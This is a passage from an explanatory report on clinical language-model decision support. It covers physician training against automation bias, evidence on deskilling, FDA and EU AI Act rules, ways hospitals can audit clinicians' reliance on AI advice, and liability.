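The Lahore group that ran the planted-error trial had already studied physicians with AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan who first completed a training course. The trial's registry entry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specifies at least ten hours on using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. After the course, the researchers randomly assigned the physicians to work through up to six vignettes in 75 minutes, either with the model and ordinary resources or with ordinary resources alone.

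Among the 58 participants who finished, the average score was 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). *Nature Health* later published the trial, according to the Lahore University of Management Sciences.

Both groups in the Pakistan trial had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of access to the model, not of the training. It therefore cannot show whether the course explains why physicians there gained more than the US physicians in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. The US physicians gained only about 2 points from GPT-4, and many of them had little experience with such tools. The two trials differ most in how physicians scored without a model, with a median of 74% in the United States and an average of 43% in Pakistan. With a model, the US physicians still scored slightly higher.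 The trained physicians using the model scored 11.5 points below the model alone, so the course had not taught them to get everything useful out of it.

The later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether trained physicians would resist wrong advice. Even after 20 hours of training, errors planted in the advice lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm.

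To answer this question, a trial would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either correct or flawed advice. Suppose training cuts the loss from 14 points to 7. If scores vary as much as they did in the planted-error trial, detecting that difference would take about 60 physicians per group, or 240 in all.

The evidence for other courses has similar gaps. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, general practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical scenarios when they used AI after a tailored course than they had before the course. The gain could come from the course, the AI's answers or practice with the test. The physicians, who had volunteered, also came to see AI as more accurate, which does not help them catch its mistakes.

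Clinicians could also learn to leave their own diagnosis out of their questions to a language model when the software does not remove it for them, because these models tend to agree with their users. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether training in AI literacy and prompting limits the harm from this tendency in problem-solving tasks. In its preliminary results, people with poorer first answers got poorer advice. After the training, the model copied users' wrong rankings less often, although other errors still carried over from the conversation.

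### Practice in checking a source

The doctors who adopted CORA's wrong answers had usually read a cited passage and thought it supported the answer. They needed practice in judging whether a passage establishes a claim, rather than a reminder to open the source.

In one possible exercise, doctors read a statement and its source passage, then judge whether the passage supports the statement fully, partly or not at all. The pairs could come from the errors described earlier. For example, the statement "The patient has a history of sepsis" would appear with a note that contains only "R/O sepsis", and a recommendation with an age range with a quotation that gives no ages. Doctors would see the answer after judging each pair.

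The nearest evidence comes from outside medicine. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who had an AI-literacy lesson with a control group on a science task. The trained students were about 16 percentage points less likely to accept prompts the researchers suggested. Both groups judged the model's answers more accurately when the prompt was specific, and this difference was larger among the trained students. The lesson may therefore help less when the prompt is vague.

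Practice also seems more likely to help than a lecture. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, a 2019 review, concludes that just telling radiologists about potential errors does not improve their perception. It recommends training them on the specific features that separate abnormal tissue from normal tissue. Reading text is a different skill, but an instruction to "watch for hallucinations" has a similar weakness, since it does not include a description of what one looks like.

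### Learning the system's errors through feedback

People can sometimes learn where a system fails by seeing it fail. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) had online workers answer selected examples and then gave them feedback. The researchers chose the examples by assuming that a person facing a new case recalls the most similar example and treats the AI's advice the same way. About half of the participants taught this way correctly identified where the AI went wrong, which improved their performance. According to *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), the method improved performance by 5%, but the AI was simulated.

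This approach depends on errors that follow a pattern. A doctor who has seen a model turn "R/O" ("rule out") into a diagnosis can watch for that error in later notes, but has no similar cue for spotting an invented symptom that fits the suspected disease.

Radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas for much longer than doctors have used language models. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues (2012) tested feedback on the use of such software. Five radiology residents and one experienced radiologist read 140 chest X-rays, 56 of which contained a small nodule. They read each image first without the software and then with its marks. After every 35 images, a researcher reviewed each case with them, showing which marks had been correct and how the reader had responded.

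| | First 70 images | Last 70 images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC without the software | 76 | 82 |
| AUROC with the software | 78 | 84 |
| Correct marks that readers dismissed | 16 | 16 |
| False marks that readers accepted | 10 | 6 |

The readers may have become better at reading X-rays, although the improvement was not statistically significant. The software added about 2 points to the AUROC both before and after the feedback, so the readers did not become better at using it. There was also little over-reliance to correct, since the six readers accepted only 16 of the roughly 1,560 false marks they saw between them (260 each). They more often dismissed correct marks (32 of 192), usually on nodules that were hard to see. Feedback may not help much when the reader still cannot tell a faint nodule from the background.

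De Boo and colleagues also cite more favorable results. After one day of training with software for CT scans of the colon, readers found more lesions but raised more false alarms and took longer, which looks like greater reliance on the software. In mammography, four weeks of training improved both the detection of cancers and the recognition of healthy breasts, which suggests better judgment.

Training with feedback on real cases is practical for images. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the vendor trained 22 readers with a ten-minute video and 100 cases that showed the AI's decision, the correct answer and the location of any cancer. All the readers had this training, so the study cannot isolate its effect.

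### A lecture followed by a chatbot case

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026, *BMC Medical Education*) describes a pilot with 185 second-year medical students. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. The overall gain was statistically clear and was largest among students with low initial scores. Part of that pattern is automatic, because those students had more room to improve, and a student who started with a perfect score could only stay level or do worse.

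Every student attended the lecture, so the pilot cannot show whether it helped. Some students might also have changed their rankings on a second look without the chatbot. Even after the lecture, some students ended up with a worse ranking.

The students also rated how strongly the chatbot had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues infer that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, but a student whom the chatbot had misled could accurately rate its influence as strong. Asking students whether the chatbot had made their answer better or worse would test this more directly.

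AI literacy cannot make up for missing medical knowledge. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

### Making a habit of answering first

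Training doctors to answer before they see the advice, when nothing requires them to, is harder than using software that enforces this order, as some of the workflows described earlier do. In a study led by Talwalkar (2026), medical students formed their own judgments before combining their notes with AI-written ones. The researchers found no harm to clinical reasoning among students who already wrote good notes, and they suggest that this order of work may be the reason. But the researchers required the order, so the study does not show that students would keep to it on a ward.

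Educators have proposed ways to practice the habit. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends an independent first assessment, simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and a pause when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. *When clinical AI and learner reasoning conflict* (2026) suggests four steps for discussing such a conflict with a learner: surface it, explore it, evaluate it and decide. Neither paper tests the training it proposes.

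### Whether warnings make doctors reject good advice

Even a short warning can reduce a language model's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a model that tried to change their political views. Beliefs changed about half as much among participants who received a brief warning that such models can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' trust in generative AI.

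That result is encouraging, but the model always had instructions to persuade, so resisting it was never a mistake. A clinical system, however, is usually right. If a warning had halved the influence of both correct and incorrect advice, doctors in most of the studies described so far would have lost more than they gained.

Other experiments give some reason to worry that training may make reliance worse. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) showed people an AI's weaknesses by having them debug it. The researchers expected this to improve reliance, but it did not, and they caution that showing people an AI's weaknesses may lead them to reject good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial for people who misjudged their own ability. Overall, it had no significant effect on reliance, but participants who had underestimated themselves performed worse afterwards and relied on the AI less appropriately.

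A hospital could test its own warning about AI with the design used in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. Radiologists in that study read 15 mammograms after watching a video on the strengths of medical AI, a video on its pitfalls, a video on both, or no video. Comparing the groups' decisions separately for correct and incorrect advice would show whether the warning improves judgment or only lowers reliance on AI.

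### How long the benefit lasts

The trials of language-model training above tested physicians once, so they do not show whether the benefit lasts for months. De Boo and colleagues cite an estimate that readers need about two years to learn to use mammography software fully, but nobody had tested that estimate systematically. Knowledge of one system's errors also becomes outdated, for example if a vendor's update fixes the "R/O" mistake and introduces a different one that doctors have not learned to look for.

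### Loss of unaided skill

Doctors who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from a Polish colonoscopy study that Sánchez discusses. When doctors worked without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

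*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
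| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no loss of skill in either group. The 36.3% reflects a change in who performed the colonoscopies rather than a lasting gain. The three less experienced doctors with the highest detection rates at the start performed 41% of their group's colonoscopies in the first phase and 71% in the last. Adjusting for which doctor performed each procedure almost eliminates the difference (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). AI therefore helped these doctors while they were using it, but did not noticeably improve their skill without it.

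The study does not rule out some loss of skill. In both groups, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall found in Poland, so the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to.

Neither study concerns written diagnosis, where a doctor might lose the ability to build a list of possible causes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, reports that the studies it covered rarely raised loss of skill and did not systematically evaluate it over time. Trainees risk never acquiring the skill in the first place. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, warn that fluent, ready-made answers may leave learners with shallower knowledge. This is another reason for trainees to answer before seeing the system's answer, even when the system is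 more accurate than they are.

### A 90-minute session

A lecture alone is hard to justify on this evidence, so most of the training time in the plan below is for practice. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

| Minutes | Activity | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Explain how the system produces its evidence, how often it is wrong and which errors recur | Weak: longer courses did not remove the harm from wrong advice |
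| 15 | Judge ten statements against their source passages, with the answer after each | Indirect: one study of students on a science task; untested for diagnosis |
| 40 | Diagnose eight short cases before seeing the advice, then revise the answer and see the correct diagnosis | Moderate for answering first; mixed for feedback |
| 10 | Discuss the cases with wrong advice with a senior colleague | Hayden and colleagues recommend it; untested on its own |
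| 20 | Take a test of six new cases without feedback, three with wrong advice | A measurement, not a lesson |

The wrong advice should come from a log of the system's own errors. The breast-screening readers saw 100 cases rather than eight, but written cases take much longer. In the earlier Lahore trial, physicians who had the model averaged ten minutes per vignette, so 100 would take them almost 17 hours. Fitting even eight cases into 40 minutes requires much shorter histories than those vignettes had.

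Three of the eight practice cases could contain wrong advice, so that doctors see several kinds of error. The instructor should tell them that this rate is far higher than they should expect in clinical work, and repeat the system's real error rate. Otherwise the session may teach them to reject good advice.

To find out whether the session works, the hospital can randomly assign half the doctors to take the test before the training and half to take it afterwards. Everyone still gets trained, and the first half serves as the untrained group. If each half has 40 doctors, and they are right at first in 70% of the cases with wrong advice, each half would supply 84 exposures. That is roughly enough to detect a rise in RSR from 60% to 80%, though the hospital would need more doctors if answers from the same doctor tend to be alike. It should also report RAIR, to show whether doctors have begun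 to reject correct advice.

A second test three months later, with new cases, would show whether the benefit lasts. To check whether doctors have lost unaided skill, the test could include a few cases without any advice. The hospital would need to have recorded unaided answers at the start for comparison, and a few cases per doctor will reveal only a large change across the whole group.

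## Putting a system into use and watching it

After a hospital has chosen a display and trained its doctors, it still has to find out whether the law treats the software as a medical device and whether doctors use it safely with real patients. The software's legal status depends partly on the evidence it displays.

### The American test

US law has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the law firm Cooley explains in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of the exemption on January 6, 2026, and made a minor correction on January 29. According to the current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempt software must meet four criteria:

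1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records, guidelines or published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

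FDA counts a heart-tracing report as medical information if a clinician has already noted atrial fibrillation in it. Software exempt from device regulation may therefore read that report, but software that detects atrial fibrillation from the tracing itself is a device.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, method and validation results in plain language. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data. FDA gives two examples of software that fails this criterion. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram, but the doctor can't see which facts it took from the record or which of them mattered most. The other ranks treatments for depression using published studies, but does not provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. By the same reasoning, a product that cites articles its users cannot open might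 also fail.

FDA also warns that automation bias increases in urgent situations, because users have too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, however well it displays its evidence. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's reading, notes that FDA still has not defined "time-critical", though the examples help a little. A sepsis alarm is a device, and so is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a similar prediction without such a short time frame. A tool that looks for pulmonary edema in intensive care could easily count as a device, while one that searches outpatient records for overlooked signs of cancer might not.

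### The European duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, disregard it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

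### A displayed basis is not always a reviewed one

Both rules concern what doctors are able to do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show they meet the fourth criterion, but a doctor who can find a source in a test may never open it on a ward. Reading the source isn't always enough either, since CORA's doctors had to assess every cited passage and still adopted 17 wrong answers. Awareness of automation bias also has limits. Trained physicians in Pakistan scored 14 points lower when the advice they received contained errors.

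The FDA also does not review the accuracy of exempt software before it reaches hospitals. A hospital should therefore not treat the exemption as evidence of safety, and has to measure for itself how accurate the software is and how much clinicians rely on it.

### What the PreA trial could detect

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few trials in working clinics to look for automation bias. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and then writes a report with up to three possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. The researchers randomized 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, and their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with PreA and 4.4 minutes without it.

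Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists were simply adopting PreA's assessments by training a classifier to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on patients who had not. The classifier did no better than chance (p = 0.81). The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption, but the test was much too weak to support that claim.

The classifier compared groups of notes and did not check each note against its report. If PreA usually suggested what specialists would have written anyway, the two groups of notes would look alike even if specialists had accepted every suggestion, because both groups of patients had similar illnesses. Specialists also read the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to prevent copying, so any who adopted a diagnosis had to write it in their own words. A separate comparison considered only the number of diagnoses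 in each note, so it would not have detected a right diagnosis being replaced by a wrong one.

The test sample was also small, at about 290 notes, a third of the 876 the researchers had. If PreA had changed one note in ten in a way the classifier always recognized, the classifier would be right 55% of the time instead of 50%, assuming equal groups. But chance alone can move the result by almost 6 points either way.

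In a later comparison, PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's notes in 66.7% of cases. In most of the others, the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. Where the specialist had recorded one, agreement was at least 92%. This could mean that PreA was accurate, that specialists followed it, or both. The researchers could not tell which because patients in the control group never talked to PreA, so there were no PreA reports to compare with notes by specialists who had not seen them.

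### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult has much more evidence from ordinary care. It runs inside the electronic record at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. As the clinician types, GPT-4o checks the entries and shows a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. In the network's first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinics had to promote the tool to get clinicians to use it.

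A randomized trial followed in 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a physician, to use the record with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The reversal probably reflects differences between clinics, since one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's. The estimate is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

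Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as an improvement in decisions. But clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the decisions. However, a 14-day outcome can miss real benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a delay in finding such a defect might not cause harm within two weeks.

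The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and the results point mainly to under-reliance.

| Experts' rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |

Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Of those 716, at most 82 involved advice rated neutral or worse, and at most 195 involved full adherence. That leaves at least 439 unjustified decisions in which the clinician followed sound advice only partly or not at all.

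Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a lung cancer study outside the clinic, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. They scored treatment plans out of 100 by how fully they covered what experts considered necessary. The system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those physicians wrote with its help, although physicians may have left out things they considered obvious.

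The Kenyan review is less informative about over-reliance because it included only 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts. If clinicians had followed half of them, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 35% to 65%. The review also covered only red alerts. A green signal beside a wrong diagnosis could reassure a clinician who was about to reconsider it, so a hospital that uses such signals should audit some of the green ones too.

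### Silent running

Before doctors see any output, the hospital can run the system on current patients and store what it would have displayed. Staff later compare the stored output with the doctors' diagnoses and test results. They can also check whether the system finds all the notes and responds in time to be useful.

Silent running also provides the baseline that the PreA trial lacked. Suppose the hidden suggestion is wrong for 60 patients, and doctors independently make the same mistake for 15 of them (25%). If doctors later agree with 50% of visible wrong suggestions, seeing the suggestion probably accounts for about half of that agreement, provided the patients are similar.

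The hospital should log exactly what each doctor sees, including the model version. In the AI Consult trial, a configuration error gave some control-group clinicians access to the tool, which affected 45 consultations before staff corrected it. The hospital should also repeat the silent run after each vendor update.

### A pilot that records the first answer

Next, a few doctors use the system with real patients. For a random fifth of non-urgent patients, the doctor enters a diagnosis before the software displays anything, so that the hospital can calculate RAIR and RSR. If one case in ten is an exposure, where the doctor is right at first and the advice is wrong, collecting 50 exposures takes 500 recorded cases, and therefore 2,500 non-urgent patients. A smaller hospital may need to pool its results with others.

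A tool like AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already entered. This makes it easier to record what the clinician wrote before seeing the tool's advice, because the software only has to save that first version before displaying the advice.

The hospital should also decide in advance what would make it pause the pilot. In the AI Consult trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. A hospital could decide to pause after, for example, one death linked to wrong advice or three serious delays in treatment.

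### Routine tracking

Once the system is in general use, asking every doctor to answer before consulting it may take too much time. The hospital can still track four things, though none is enough on its own.

| Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Doctors reject less advice, but it has not become more accurate | The cases have become easier |
| Source openings | Doctors open fewer sources | The display now prints the passage, so there is less need to |
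| Time | Doctors accept long recommendations within seconds | They had already reached the same diagnosis |
| Later-confirmed diagnoses | More accepted diagnoses turn out to be wrong | Doctors are ordering more follow-up tests, which reveal more errors |

Later diagnoses should be used with particular care to judge the system's accuracy, because they may repeat its suggestions. If a doctor accepts the system's suggestion of pneumonia and nobody questions it, the discharge summary will also list pneumonia, and the system will appear to have been right. Test results, return visits and calls to patients are better evidence. In the AI Consult trial, research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

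### Why a low override rate proves little

A low override rate can mean that the advice is good or that doctors accept it without checking.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 | 15 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 10 | 35 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 135 |

Doctors on ward A override 80% of the wrong recommendations. Doctors on ward B override only 10%, and they accept more than 13 times as many wrong recommendations as those on ward A. A dashboard that displayed only overrides would show no difference between the wards. Reviewing the overrides would reveal that most of ward B's were mistakes, but it would miss the 135 wrong recommendations that ward B's doctors accepted.

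### Auditing accepted recommendations

The hospital therefore has to review a random sample of accepted recommendations. An acceptance is harmful if the recommendation was wrong and following it led, or could have led, to the wrong treatment or a serious delay. If the true rate of harmful acceptance is *p*, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a rate of 1%, a sample of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one. The middle column of the table gives the sample size needed to raise that chance to 95%. The last column gives the approximate size needed to estimate the rate to within half its value, for example 2% to within 1 percentage point.

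| True rate of harmful acceptance | Cases needed to find at least one | Cases needed to estimate the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,060 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,520 |
| 2% | 149 | 750 |
| 5% | 59 | 290 |

Suppose doctors accept 6,000 recommendations in three months, and reviewers find 6 harmful acceptances in a random sample of 300. The estimated rate is 2%, or 120 patients, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 55 to 260 patients. If reviewers find 12 in the next quarter's sample, the increase could still be due to chance. To reliably detect a rise from 2% to 4%, they would need to review about 1,140 cases in each quarter.

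A hospital can find more errors with the same effort by reviewing extra cases in which the doctor did not open the source, but it must then weight the results by group size. Suppose doctors opened the source for 1,500 of the 6,000 recommendations and not for the other 4,500. Reviewers check 150 from each group and find 1 harmful acceptance in the first and 6 in the second. The unweighted rate is 7 out of 300, or 2.3%. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated 10 + 180 = 190 patients with harmful acceptances, or 3.2%.

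Reviewers can over-rely on the system too, so they should read the record and the later results before they see its recommendation. Two reviewers should judge each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements, as in the AI Consult trial. At ten minutes per case, two reviewers would need 100 hours between them for 300 cases. The hospital cannot tell from the audit which mistakes the doctors would have made without the system. For that, it needs the first answers from the pilot or the baseline from silent running.

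### Planted test errors

Real exposures are rare, so a hospital may be tempted to plant some. Airports do this by occasionally showing baggage scanner operators an image of a weapon that is not there. The operator learns within seconds that it was a test, and no passenger is harmed.

A false snippet in a real patient's record is far more dangerous. A doctor may read it, get called away and order a drug before the correction appears, or copy it into a note that other doctors trust. Hospitals should not plant errors in live care, even if they correct them quickly.

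Testing how doctors respond to wrong advice is safer on closed cases, in a separate copy of the record, than on live ones. If ten doctors each review 15 cases, five of them with wrong advice, and are right at first in 70% of those five, the test yields 35 chances to see whether wrong advice changes a correct answer. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which cases contain errors. Managers should not use individual results for discipline, because doctors who fear punishment may reject good advice to be safe. A weakness of this method is that doctors probably check more carefully when they know a case is a test.

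In live care, the hospital can instead hide the system for a random selection of patients, who receive the usual care. This shows the system's overall effect without introducing false information. As evidence of benefit grows, hiding the system becomes harder to justify.

### Who is liable

Suppose OpenEvidence or a similar product recommends a drug and cites a real guideline, but the guideline advises against that drug for patients with kidney failure. A doctor prescribes it to a patient with kidney failure, and the patient is harmed. The law on liability in such cases is unsettled and varies by country, so this is only a general outline.

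The doctor is the most obvious person to sue. In the United States, a malpractice case usually depends on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have in the same circumstances. A citation does not remove the duty to take reasonable care, and it may even weaken the doctor's defense if the doctor could have seen the warning with one click. A doctor who followed a genuine but outdated guideline would probably have a stronger defense, particularly if the display gave no date.

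A hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes, and possibly for choosing the product carelessly or ignoring signs that it was failing. An audit that finds a problem protects patients only if somebody acts on it, and if nobody does, the audit could be used as evidence against the hospital.

The vendor may be liable for a defective product, but it can argue that the doctor was supposed to check. FDA's fourth criterion could strengthen that argument, since exempt software must be intended for doctors who do not rely primarily on its recommendations. Displaying sources helps keep a product outside device regulation, and may therefore also help its vendor shift blame to the doctor. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software as a product, which should make it easier for patients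 to claim against vendors.

A hospital's contract with the vendor should specify, among other things, who pays when a citation does not support the answer and how much notice the vendor must give before changing the model. The hospital should also keep a copy of what the doctor saw, with the cited passage and the model version. Without that copy, it may be impossible to establish later whether a warning was on the screen.
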